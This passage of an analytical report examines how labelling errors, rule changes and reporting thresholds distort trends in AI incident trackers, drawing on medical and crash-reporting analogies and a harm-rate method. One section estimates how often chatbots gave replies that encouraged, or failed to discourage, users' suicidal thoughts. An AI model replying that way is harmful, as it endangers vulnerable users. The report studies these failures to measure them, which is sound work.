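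AI incident trackers could publish similar ranges, but they would first need to do their own checks. Lambros and Wilson measured the share of correct labels only for the security records, not for the AIAAIC records, which are much closer to what most trackers contain. After a court or safety investigator publishes findings on an incident, trackers could also label it again from those findings and compare the result with the labels based on the first news articles. This would reveal errors that two people reading the same early article would not find.

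### Mislabelled bugs and deaths

Researchers in software and medicine have reread records to see how often the labels are wrong. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, examined more than 7,000 issue reports from five open-source projects. They found that 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs led to a new feature, a change to the documentation or a reorganisation of the code rather than a bug fix.

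These errors affect software that predicts where bugs will occur. Such software learns from a project's history which files tend to be faulty, counting a file as faulty if developers changed it in response to a bug report. Herzig and colleagues found that an average of 39% of the files marked as defective had never had a bug. A program trained on this history would partly learn where developers add features. Similarly, a company that used failure labels from an incident database to decide what to test could test for the wrong failures if the labels were mistaken. Herzig and colleagues recommended that researchers check their data by hand.

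Medical device reports have a more serious labelling problem. In the FDA's MAUDE database, whoever files a report classifies it as a death, an injury, a malfunction or "other". The FDA requires "death" if the cause of death is unknown or the device may have contributed to it. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani et al., 2021) used language-processing software to find reports whose text showed that the patient had died, and then checked which category the filer had chosen.

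The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported that, in a sample of 1,000 medical device reports, 23% of those about patients who had died were in a category other than death. Its own investigation of implants had found the same problem. A summary by PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, gives about 17% for device events that resulted in death. Some of these reports may have followed the rules, because the patient may have died of something clearly unrelated to the device. But at these rates, the true number of reports about patients who died would be about 20% to 30% higher than a count based on category alone.

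Many of the reports come from manufacturers, which have an interest in choosing "malfunction" over "death". AI trackers mostly avoid this conflict because their editors or software choose the labels. If companies begin to supply reports under new laws, trackers should check the companies' categories before using them. They could also apply Lalani and colleagues' method by searching the articles behind every record with no listed deaths for words such as "died" and "fatal".

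### How labelling errors create a trend

If error rates stayed the same every year, a chart might have the wrong level but would usually still show the right direction. The larger danger is that they change. Two rates matter. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that get the label, and the false-positive rate is the share of other incidents that get it by mistake. Together with the true share, they determine what a chart shows:

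observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

In the invented example below, a tracker adds 1,000 incidents in each of two years, and 20% of each year's incidents are privacy violations. Sensitivity stays at 90%, but the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 10%.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| True privacy incidents | 200 | 200 |
| True privacy incidents with the label | 180 | 180 |
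| Other incidents with the label | 40 | 80 |
| All incidents with the label | 220 (22%) | 260 (26%) |

The chart would show an 18% increase in privacy incidents although their actual number had not changed. This could happen even with the same labellers and instructions. For instance, if more stories about sexual deepfakes of real people appeared, labellers might classify more of them as privacy violations even if the tracker's rules put them in another category. A new labelling model could have the same effect.

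Better labelling can also look like an increase in harm. If reporters filed 77% of the relevant deaths in MAUDE correctly one year and all of them the next, recorded deaths would rise by 30% even if the same number of people died.

Labelling errors that occur at constant rates make real changes look smaller. If the true share of incidents in a category rose from 20% to 30%, labelling with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would show a rise from 22% to 30.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. With 60% sensitivity and a 20% false-positive rate, it would show a rise from 28% to 32%, which a reader might dismiss as chance.

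False positives distort rare categories most. If only 2% of incidents belong to a category, a labeller with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would apply the label to 6.7% of incidents. Nearly three-quarters of those labels would be wrong, even though the labeller was right about 95% of all incidents. A tracker that reports only overall accuracy could therefore hide the fact that most of a category's labels are wrong.

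An analyst who knows the error rates can reverse the formula:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the second year above, this gives (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20, which is correct. But the analyst needs separate error rates for each year, and small checks can't estimate them precisely enough. If somebody checks 100 incidents outside the category and finds five with the label, the true false-positive rate could be from about 2% to 11%. That range includes both rates in the example, so the check could not show whether the increase was real.

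Rereading every record that has the label is often easier. In the example, this would leave 180 privacy incidents in each year, and the increase would disappear. The AIID adds only about 300 incidents a year, so if 26% had the label, an editor would need to reread about 80. This would not find privacy incidents that the labeller had missed, so the editor should also search the other records for likely cases or reread a random sample of them.

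## When the rules change

A series break is a change in rules or methods that makes counts from before and after it not directly comparable. Changing any of the choices described so far can cause one. Some breaks appear as a jump on a chart, but others are hard to see because the new rule takes effect gradually or a real change in incidents hides its effect.

### AIM's new software

AIM used traditional machine learning to find incidents until November 2024, when, according to the OECD, it switched to language models. The OECD published its definitions of an incident and a hazard in May 2024, so AIM's oldest entries predate both the definitions and the switch.

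The OECD is now using a language model to relabel the entries it collected before November 2024. This should make the labels more consistent, but it could make the counts less comparable. Relabelling can remove old entries that were never AI incidents, but it can't add incidents that the old software missed. To find those, the OECD would have to search the old news again, and it mentions only relabelling existing entries.

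Suppose the news covers 1,000 real incidents every year. The old software finds 600 of them and adds 200 false ones. The new software finds 900 and adds 50 false ones. When the OECD runs the new software on the old entries, it keeps 540 of the 600 real incidents and 10 of the 200 false ones.

| What the OECD does with the old year | Old year | New year | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 800 | 950 | 19% |
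| Relabels the entries it has | 550 | 950 | 73% |
| Searches the old news again | 950 | 950 | None |

In this example, relabelling makes each old entry more trustworthy and the false trend almost four times as large.

The size of the real break is unknown because the OECD's description of the change gives no counts from before and after it. The older totals may also keep changing until the relabelling is finished, so AIM's figure for 2023 could depend on when someone looks it up.

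The break also affects the count of AIM entries about chatbots and self-harm, which Mengesha and colleagues found rose nearly tenfold from 2024 to 2025. Better detection probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since matching records in the AIID rose sixfold without any such change. But the software could easily account for the difference between the two increases.

More breaks in AIM's data are likely, because the OECD is developing a way for anyone to submit incidents and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These sources would fill some of the gaps in news coverage and raise AIM's total. If AIM marked the source of each entry, analysts could still chart the incidents found through news alone.

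### New labels in the AIID and the MIT tracker

The AIID issued the second version of its guide on 1 October 2026. The new version adds or expands labels for AI agents, coding assistants and AI systems used inside companies, and for harmed interests such as privacy and environmental quality. Atherton and McGregor do not require editors to research the system behind an old record each time they edit that record. A chart of records labelled "AI agent systems" would therefore probably show a rise after the change even if agents caused no more harm than before. The rise might begin somewhat before October, because the guide partly describes what editors were already doing.

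Editors may add the new labels to an old record when the evidence is clear, so the records they reopen are the most likely to get the new labels. These records will often be famous cases with new lawsuits or investigations. A search for coding assistants in 2024 might then find the well-known incidents and miss the obscure ones.

The guide also warns that merging duplicate names can change a company's total without any new incident. If 30 records list "Example AI" as the developer and 12 others list "Example AI Inc.", merging the names raises the company's total from 30 to 42, which could move it past a rival with 35. Editors are also supposed to replace or remove uninformative "Unknown" labels, so a fall in incidents with an "unknown" developer might not mean the public had learned who made the systems.

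Atherton and McGregor recommend that researchers record the date of any data they download. A researcher with copies from September and December 2026 could also compare the same records in both to distinguish relabelling from new events.

It is too early to tell whether the guide has changed the number of incidents. At its mid-2026 pace, the AIID would add about 100 records in two months, and a difference of about 25% in either direction could be due to chance.

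The MIT tracker used to rate ten types of harm and now rates 13. The MIT AI Risk Initiative does not give the date of the change, but the pilot it reported in June 2026 still used ten. The tracker's website offers ratings in all 13 categories for each incident, so the current charts may contain no break. The change matters when somebody compares them with an older download or publication. If the other ratings stay the same, adding three types can raise the count of incidents with severe harm of any type but cannot lower it. For example, a chatbot that drove a user into a severe mental health crisis without physical injury might have had no severe rating before, and would now have one for psychological harm.

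The ratings may have changed, however, because MIT has repeatedly revised its labelling software in response to errors. An analyst who wants a continuous series should count only the ten original types and take all the ratings from a single download.

### Robotaxi crashes after June 2025

A change in the law can alter counts even if every tracker keeps its rules. For example, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has a crash-reporting order for automated driving systems, which do all the driving themselves in at least some conditions. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes on 16 June 2025.

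Companies previously had to report every crash with any property damage, according to the robotaxi company Waymo (2025). They must still report any crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Any other crash now has to be reported only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or object.

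Suppose a driver rolls into a waiting robotaxi and causes $600 of damage. The robotaxi's operator had to report such a crash in May 2025 but not in July. If the robotaxi had rolled into the other car instead, the operator would have had to report it in both months. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency designed the new reporting limits to filter out many cases in which somebody else hit a stationary automated vehicle, since it learns little from minor ones.

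This is sensible for finding defects, but it changes the mix of reported crashes. If other drivers caused 80 of 100 minor collisions by hitting a robotaxi, and 50 of those 80 fell below the new threshold, the share of reported collisions caused by the robotaxi hitting something would double from 20% to 40%. A reader who didn't know about the amendment might conclude that robotaxis had become worse drivers.

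Even experts can misjudge what the 2025 amendment removed. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, says that until the amendment, companies had to log minor incidents as crashes, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Under the order's wording, companies would probably still have to report that scrape if it caused any damage, because the order sets no minimum damage cost for crashes involving only one vehicle.

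Under the amendment, usually only one company also has to report a crash when several are responsible for the same vehicle, so the same number of crashes produces fewer reports. Crashes involving driver-assistance systems no longer have to be reported only because a vehicle was towed away. Waymo notes that the form no longer has a field for whether the police were investigating. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* puts reports from before and after the change in separate files.

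The count did not visibly fall after the threshold rose. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 matching incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, although the higher threshold applied for more than half of 2025. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) combined the old and new files, removed duplicates and kept 2,450 crashes. Of these, 828 happened between 2021 and 2024 and 1,622 between January 2025 and August 2026, so the monthly average rose from about 20 to 81. Robotaxis also drove much further, so the amendment may still have kept the count lower than it would otherwise have been, as Waymo expected, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA gives a measurement of this effect.

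Jang's totals allow a rough check. If the amendment removed many minor crashes, serious ones should make up a larger share of the rest.

| Definition of a serious crash | 2021–2024 | January 2025–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evident injury, airbag or any tow | 29% | 50% |
| Evident injury, airbag or tow of the other vehicle | 14% | 16% |
| Evident injury or airbag | 12% | 13% |
| A language model judges the crash serious enough for a police report | 28% | 15% |

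The answer depends almost entirely on the definition. The large rise in the first row comes mostly from tows of the automated vehicles themselves. Jang points out that operators tow any car that can't resume driving on its own, whatever the damage, so these tows are a poor measure of severity. The model's judgement moves in the opposite direction, and it is unclear why.

The share of crashes with an injury or airbag deployment is the best guide of the four, and it hardly changed. If the amendment had removed 40% of all crashes from the count, none with an injury or airbag deployment, that share should have risen from 12% to about 21%. Either the amendment removed far fewer crashes, or something else offset the rise. More trips without passengers could have offset it, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. The later period also includes more than five months under the old rules.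 The amendment's effect on the count therefore can't be established from these totals.

Waymo handled the rule change well. It stopped comparing its property-damage crashes with those of human drivers but kept the comparisons for injuries and airbag deployments, which companies had to report under both versions of the order. The same method works whenever a reporting threshold rises. Since analysts can't recover the minor crashes that companies stopped reporting, they can remove minor crashes from the earlier data so that both periods are counted the same way.

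NHTSA refused to change the order's 30-second window, partly because a new window could make trends harder to compare. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which could bring further changes.

### Keeping old categories or replacing them

A tracker could avoid most of these problems by never changing its categories, but then more and more incidents would end up under "other", as they would in a taxonomy written before transformers. Constant revision, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, breaks comparisons over time.

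Trackers can avoid part of the dilemma by adding new categories under old ones. If a tracker divided its category for language-model systems into chatbots and agents in 2026, the two new series would start that year, and the broader one would continue without a break. This fails when a new category takes cases from several old ones. If a tracker moved records from chatbots, cars and trading software into a new "AI agents" category, all three older series would drop.

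Keeping both sets of labels for a while takes more effort, but it works for any kind of revision, and medicine has done it for decades.

### How medicine measures a break

Countries classify deaths with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which is revised every 10 to 20 years. The United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth in 1999. Because the tenth revision had new categories and new rules for choosing the underlying cause of death, many deaths were counted under a different cause than they would have been under the ninth.

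To measure the effect, the CDC, the US public health agency, took a large sample of death certificates from 1996 and coded every death under both revisions. CDC's *ICD9 ICD10 comparability file documentation* calls this a comparability study or bridge-coding study. It produces a ratio for each cause:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

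Both numbers come from the same deaths, so any difference is due to the classification. The State of Michigan lists these ratios:

| Cause of death | Comparability ratio |
|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.55 |
| Kidney disease | 1.23 |
| Septicaemia (blood poisoning) | 1.19 |
| Heart disease | 0.99 |
| Pneumonia and influenza | 0.70 |

A state with 100 deaths from Alzheimer's disease in 1998 should therefore have expected about 155 in 1999, even if actual mortality had not changed. Pneumonia deaths would have seemed to fall by 30%.

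To compare the two years, an analyst multiplies the 1998 figure by the ratio. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services does this for septicaemia and gets 379 deaths for 1998, compared with 376 actual deaths in 1999. The unadjusted 1998 figure was about 318 (379 divided by 1.19). Without the adjustment, deaths from septicaemia would have appeared to rise by 18% in a year, although they had hardly changed.

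The CDC warns that the national ratios may be wrong for a particular age group, race or sex, because different groups die of different things within the same broad cause. A ratio calculated from all of an AI tracker's incidents could likewise be wrong for a single country or company.

The drug-safety dictionary MedDRA changes in small steps, with a new version every March and September. The March version can change any level of the hierarchy, while the September version changes only the two most detailed levels. Its maintainers mark an outdated lowest level term "non-current" rather than deleting it, so that old records remain readable. Companies and regulators state which version they used, and may recode older data when a new one comes out.

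Frequent updates let MedDRA add new conditions quickly, and each update usually affects few records. But if an update splits one term into two, a safety team could see reports under the original term fall and think the problem is going away. AI trackers change fast enough to need a similar schedule, and they should at least number every version, as MedDRA does.

### The pregnancy checkbox

A new question on a form can have a larger effect than a new classification. In 2003 the standard US death certificate gained a checkbox for whether a woman was pregnant when she died or had been in the previous year. Officials knew that the old certificates missed many maternal deaths, meaning deaths from pregnancy-related causes during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end. States adopted the checkbox at different times over the following 14 years, so the recorded national rate of maternal deaths rose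 gradually, which made the rise look much more like a worsening health crisis than the result of a new form.

Government statisticians later recoded deaths from 2015 and 2016 without using the box (Hoyert, Uddin and Miniño, 2020). They got 8.7 maternal deaths per 100,000 births in both years, compared with 20.9 and 21.8 with the box. The rate in 2002, before the box, was 8.9, so on this evidence the box explains essentially the whole increase.

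MacDorman and colleagues (2016) disagree. They used the states' different adoption dates to estimate what the earlier rates would have been if every state had already had the box. For 48 states and Washington, DC, the estimated rate rose from 18.8 in 2000 to 23.8 in 2014, or about 27%. By this estimate, the box explains most but not all of the apparent increase, and the older figures missed about half of the deaths.

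Joseph and colleagues (2024) instead counted only deaths where the certificate also mentioned pregnancy among the causes. By this method the rate barely changed, from 10.2 in 1999–2002 to 10.4 in 2018–2021, while the official method showed a rise from 9.65 to 23.6. The CDC objected that their method misses many real maternal deaths. This is a fair criticism of the rates themselves, and the missed deaths may distort the trend too, because doctors who can tick a pregnancy box have less reason to mention the pregnancy elsewhere on the certificate.

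The box also creates false cases when it is ticked by mistake. Texas recorded 147 maternal deaths in 2012, but Baeva and colleagues (2018) checked other records and found 56. Mistakes were especially common for older women, so from the 2018 data onwards the official method ignores the box for women aged 45 and over. This change probably made the figures more accurate, but it also created another break in the data series.

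The same could happen with AI if police forces added an "AI involved" box to their fraud reports. Recorded AI fraud would rise as each force adopted the new form, partly because officers had started asking about AI and partly because some would tick the box on a hunch. If forces adopted the form at different times, researchers could compare forces with and without it. They would also need to investigate a sample of the ticked reports to check whether AI was involved.

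### Double coding an AI tracker

Double coding means labelling the same records under both the old rules and the new ones. A tracker would need to keep a complete copy of the old instructions and publish the ratio between the two counts for each category. The AIID and the MIT tracker are small enough to double code every record.

Suppose a tracker codes a sample of its records under both the old and new rules. Under the old rules, 40 records fall in the privacy category, and under the new rules 60 do, including 36 of the original 40. The ratio is 1.5, so an analyst would multiply older privacy counts by 1.5 before comparing them with newer ones. But a different sample would give a different ratio, and the plausible range here is about 1.2 to 1.9. If privacy incidents appeared to rise by 20% after the adjustment, error in the ratio could explain the whole rise.

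AIM would need to double code the news, not just its own entries. If the OECD still has the old software in working order, it could run the old and new software on the same month of articles to see how many incidents each finds and how many both find. At about 1,000 events a day, a month would provide some 30,000 events.

Relabelling thousands of records by hand would take months, and the people doing it might gradually change how they applied the rules. Language models make relabelling far less work. Jang used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a single published set of instructions to classify crash descriptions from before and after NHTSA's amendment, so the labels do not depend on which form a company filled in.

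Relabelling with a model can introduce its own errors, though. Jang tested the model by changing details in the descriptions that should not have affected whether a crash warranted a police report, such as the company's name. The label changed anyway in about 18% of cases. So if companies began to write their reports differently after a change in the law, the model could produce a false trend even with the same instructions.

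A model also can't label what the text leaves out. Of 112 crashes in which a separate field recorded an airbag deployment, Jang found 20 that the model labelled as not needing a police report and whose descriptions never mentioned the airbag. In a news-based tracker, this problem probably affects some years more than others. An incident from 2019 may have years of court documents attached, while one from last month has a single article. A modern model may also have learned how a famous old case ended from later coverage in its training data.

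Replacing the labelling model causes a series break even when the written rules stay the same. Companies regularly withdraw old models, after which outsiders can no longer use them for double coding. Trackers should therefore run the old and new models side by side before the old one is withdrawn, or use a model with downloadable weights that they can keep. They should also keep the old labels and record the model's name and version with each label.

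Two models can still make the same mistake, so a tracker also needs a set of records that people have labelled carefully. Each new model would label this same set before replacing the old one. If people labelled 50 of the records as privacy incidents, the old model labelled 48 and the new model labelled 62, the editors would know to expect an artificial rise in privacy incidents before they published any charts. They would need to add new records to the set each year, because a model that accurately labels incidents involving chatbots from 2023 may mislabel those involving agents from 2027.

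## What a rising count can and cannot show

A tracker's count can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because people use it more, or because the tracker records more of what happens. Writing the count as a product of four terms keeps these explanations apart:

recorded count = exposure × harmful events per unit of exposure × probability that the tracker records an event × records per recorded event

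Exposure is the amount of use or contact in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Mengesha and colleagues separate the first three terms. The fourth is needed because trackers' merging rules differ so much.

Suppose people use a system 10 million times in a year and one use in 10,000 causes harm, which makes 1,000 harms. If a tracker picks up 2% of them and creates an average of 1.5 records for each, it will add 30 records that year. If it adds 60 the next year, people may have used the system twice as much, or each use may have become twice as dangerous. Journalists may have covered 4% of the harms instead of 2%, or lawsuits may have raised the average to three records per harm. Use may also have quadrupled while each use became half as dangerous.

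| Term | Choices that affect it |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Which systems count as AI; whether testing counts as well as public use |
| Harmful events per unit of exposure | Whether near harms and hazards count; how serious a harm must be; how strictly editors apply the but-for test |
| Probability of recording | Sources and languages; editors' searches; the accuracy of filtering software; whether harm without a datable event qualifies |
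| Records per event | Rules for merging, variants and campaigns; how long a tracker keeps adding articles to an entry |

The choice of categories, cause fields and labellers mostly leaves the total number of records unchanged, but it determines which category each record is counted in. A chart of one category therefore also depends on how often labellers apply that label correctly. Changing the rules partway through can alter any of these factors.

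### The AI Index totals

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI, counts 362 AIID incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The yearly count was below 100 until 2022.

A rise of 55% on numbers this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a change in the share of harms recorded could account for all of it. Trackers capture only a small fraction of harms. If the AIID recorded 1% of them in 2024 and 1.55% in 2025, its count would have risen by 55% with no change in the number of harms. Some change of this kind probably happened. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME magazine article, reports an AIID editor's view that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

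The totals also keep changing because editors continue to add old events, as Stanford HAI notes. Between May and July 2026, after the Index had taken its figures, they added at least 37 more incidents dated 2025, according to the list in Atherton's roundup. Those additions alone would bring the 2025 total to about 400. The 2024 total has grown too, partly because Atherton searched Balkan news sources in early 2026 and found events from 2023 and 2024. The previous edition of the Index also gave 233 for 2024, so the comparison may be between a new figure for 2025 and a year-old one for 2024. That would be reasonable, since editors would have had about the same time to add incidents for each year, but a reader who downloads the data today will get a different growth rate.

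The Index finds the same sharp increase in AIM, which reached 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. This confirms the rise less strongly than it seems to, because both trackers depend on the news and AIM switched to language models in November 2024, partway through its series.

OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) notes on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD conference talk, describes the share as stable. In both accounts, stories about AI harm have not grown faster than stories about AI in general. This is good evidence against reading AIM's chart as a surge in danger, but poor evidence that AI has become safer, because the amount of AI news does not measure how much people use AI. For example, a year full of stories about data-centre investments would lower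 the share even if AI caused just as much harm as before.

The number of AI harms probably rose in 2025 because use grew quickly. ChatGPT's weekly users alone grew from about 300 million in January to about 850 million in December. But the AIID's count grew much more slowly, so the totals are no reason to think that AI became more dangerous per use.

### Growing and shrinking shares

In the MIT AI Risk Repository's data, fraud and manipulation made up a growing share of incidents between 2021 and 2025, while the share made up of capability or robustness failures shrank.

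It would be easy to conclude that AI systems now fail less often. But a share can fall while the number behind it rises, as in this invented example:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Capability failures | 40 (40%) | 60 (20%) |
| Fraud and manipulation | 10 (10%) | 120 (40%) |
| Everything else | 50 (50%) | 120 (40%) |
| Total | 100 | 300 |

The number of capability failures rises by 50%, but their share of incidents halves. Even the number of failures would not show whether the systems had become more reliable, because people may have used them far more. Based on the AI Index totals for 2024 and 2025, a category's share of incidents would have to fall by more than 36% between those years for its number of incidents to fall.

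One possible explanation for the growing share of fraud is that criminals are using AI more, and some outside evidence is consistent with this. Mengesha and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that complaints about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. However, only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and the FBI had no comparable section on AI the year before. The complaints are therefore evidence that fraud rose, but they don't show how much of it involved AI.

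Counts also depend on where editors search. In the batch of records from February to April 2026, Atherton lists 22 scams that used synthetic media. Nine concern Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria, where Atherton had been searching local news and fact-checking sites. These were real cases that the database had missed. But most of them date from 2023 to 2025, so adding them raises fraud's share of the incidents recorded for those years. A similar search for robot accidents in the same countries might have raised the share of robot accidents instead.

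Claims about fraud can also gain authority as they spread. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AIID blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud a "default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, and its headline attributed the finding to a "study". The blog post was an editor's reading of recent records and did not measure how common the fraud was, though the claim may well be true.

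The OECD words its own findings more carefully. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and describes each theme's share of coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. News data can support these claims about coverage even when nobody knows how many harms went unreported.

### The changes in 2025

Booth used the MIT tracker to break down the rise by type of risk. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents involving human-computer interaction, such as delusions that chatbots had encouraged, increased. Reported malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022.

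The declines are the least certain of these findings. The article appeared in January 2026, when editors still had many events from 2025 to add. They have since added at least five records of political fakes in Kosovo between August and December 2025. Discrimination cases can take even longer to appear. One AIID record from spring 2026 concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 that followed a facial-recognition match. If most cases like this surface years later through lawsuits, the latest year will always seem to have few of them.

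Labelling could also explain part of the fall in misinformation. The MIT taxonomy gives each record one main domain, and deliberate disinformation belongs under malicious actors. If more of the false videos in 2025 came from organised campaigns, recorded misinformation would fall and recorded malicious use would rise, even if people saw as many false videos as before. An analyst could test this by counting misinformation and deliberate disinformation together.

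The increase in human-computer interaction incidents probably reflects some real increase in harm, since chatbot use grew and several families sued over deaths. But this domain has so few incidents that a few widely reported lawsuits can produce a large percentage increase. Journalists also find a harm easier to recognise and report once it has a memorable name, such as "ChatGPT psychosis".

The eightfold rise is too large for chance or late records to explain. The AIID's yearly total grew roughly three-and-a-half times over the same period, so malicious use more than doubled as a share of incidents. Better and cheaper tools for making deepfakes are a likely reason, and Booth notes that since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. But the rise doesn't show whether an average person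 became eight times as likely to be a victim, because nobody knows how many attempts there were or what share of them reached the news.

### Measuring exposure with SORT

Mengesha and colleagues designed a method for separating growth in AI use from changes in how dangerous AI is. The analyst first writes a question that specifies four things, abbreviated as SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?" Stating it this way prevents the analyst from, for example, counting teenagers one year and all users the next.

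The analyst then estimates the amount of harm and the amount of exposure in two periods. Each estimate belongs to one of four tiers:

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | Mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | User numbers multiplied by a survey result |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | A panel's estimate of undetected attacks |
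| 4 | Abstain | Experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

Dividing estimated harm by estimated exposure gives the rate of harm. Whether the rate and exposure are each rising or falling determines which of four trajectories the question falls into. Confidence in the result depends on whichever estimate is weaker, harm or exposure.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
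|---|---|---|
| **Rate of harm rising** | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: protect those still affected |
| **Rate of harm falling** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue what works |

If the analyst can't establish either direction, the question is unclassifiable. Three of the five worked cases end this way, including wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors. The AIID had six matching records for each of 2022 and 2024, but a language model estimated that those records covered six people in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases in each year. Depending on the measure, wrongful arrests either stayed level or at least doubled. Abstaining was the right decision, and it also identifies a figure nobody has, the number of searches state and local police carried out.

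A "mitigating" trajectory is one where the rate is falling while exposure grows. The total harm can still be large and increasing, so the name can mislead.

### Chatbots and self-harm

In the most detailed SORT case, American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a reply that encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. The AIID and AIM contain few matching incidents, which could provide only a minimum, so Mengesha and colleagues built Tier 2 estimates for 2024 and 2025.

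They started from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, which reports that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Using ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot traffic and the proportion of its users in the United States, they estimated that American users of all chatbots grew from 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then applied the 0.15% to these users to estimate the number of relevant conversations.

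They used OpenAI's tests of its own models to judge the quality of the replies. They assumed that 60% of replies were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that 77% and then 91% of suicide-related replies met OpenAI's standards. The remaining 23% and 9% are close to the last two assumed figures.

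| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful responses per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | Down 44% |

Total harm therefore rose while harm per conversation fell, which is a mitigating trajectory. A government should use the total to decide how many crisis counsellors to fund, and the rate to judge whether chatbots' safeguards have improved.

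Yearly totals hide a sharp change during 2025. A monthly version of the estimate, which assumes that the number of users grew linearly, gives about 620,000 harmful responses in July and 125,000 in December, below the 2024 average of 200,000 a month. On these assumptions, harm was falling by the end of 2025, even though the yearly total rose. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

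The two halves of the result depend on different assumptions. The rise in the total depends on applying the 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025, to 2024 as well. If the true figure for 2024 was 0.25%, there would have been 4 million harmful responses in both years. The two figures differ by only 0.1 percentage points, and OpenAI describes such conversations as extremely rare and therefore hard to measure.

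The rate does not depend on the 0.15% in this way, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful responses by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of bad replies. An error in the number of conversations in a year affects both the harmful responses and the relevant conversations, so it cancels out. The fall in the rate depends on OpenAI's tests. If the improvement appeared only in the tests and not in real conversations, the rate would not have fallen. It would have risen if the models people used in 2024 had given harmful replies less than a third of the time, and there are no test results for models older than GPT-4o.

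Other companies' chatbots are a less serious problem for the rate. Even if none of them had improved after July 2025, the rate for the year would have fallen to about 0.43. But December's total would have been about 430,000, more than double the 2024 average, so the encouraging end to the year depends on competitors having improved as OpenAI did. Results could also be worse than the overall average for teenagers or on companion apps, which many of the best-known cases involve.

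Mengesha and colleagues give each estimate a range to reflect its uncertainty. They assume that the true values probably lie between half and double their estimates for harmful responses, and within a factor of 1.5 for conversations. They then draw random values from these ranges many times and classify each result. The final weights are 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

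With these ranges, the rate falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in about 13.5% and hardly changes in the rest, so the 58.6% is not the probability that the rate fell. The method subtracts the chance of a rise from the chance of a fall, which leaves about 69%, and moves everything else to "unclassifiable" as a deliberate penalty for uncertainty about the direction. The draws also treat harm and conversations as independent, although one estimate comes from the other. The weights are best read as a rough sign that the result is more likely right than wrong, because the main doubt is about the tests of the replies, which random draws cannot check.

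### Robotaxis, with better data

The method works better for robotaxis because companies must report robotaxi crashes. Reported crashes nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that robotaxis drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The weights are 91% mitigating and 2.1% escalating.

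The 2025 mileage is the less reliable figure. It comes from scaling up Waymo's announced mileage using two estimates of the company's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Even using only the 68% estimate, which gives the fewest total miles, the crash rate would still have fallen, to about 7.5.

The higher reporting threshold from June 2025 is a harder problem, because it made minor crashes less likely to be recorded. At the 2024 rate, robotaxis would have had about 1,760 crashes in 2025, not the 1,021 in the official data. The new rule could explain the whole fall only if it had removed about 740 crashes from the data in six and a half months, well over half of the crashes in that period. That seems unlikely, so the rate probably did fall, though perhaps by less than it did in the official data.

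### When a stable bias cancels out

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a bias that stays the same disappears when an analyst compares two periods. The decomposition gives the exact condition:

growth in records = growth in harmful events × growth in (probability of recording × records per event)

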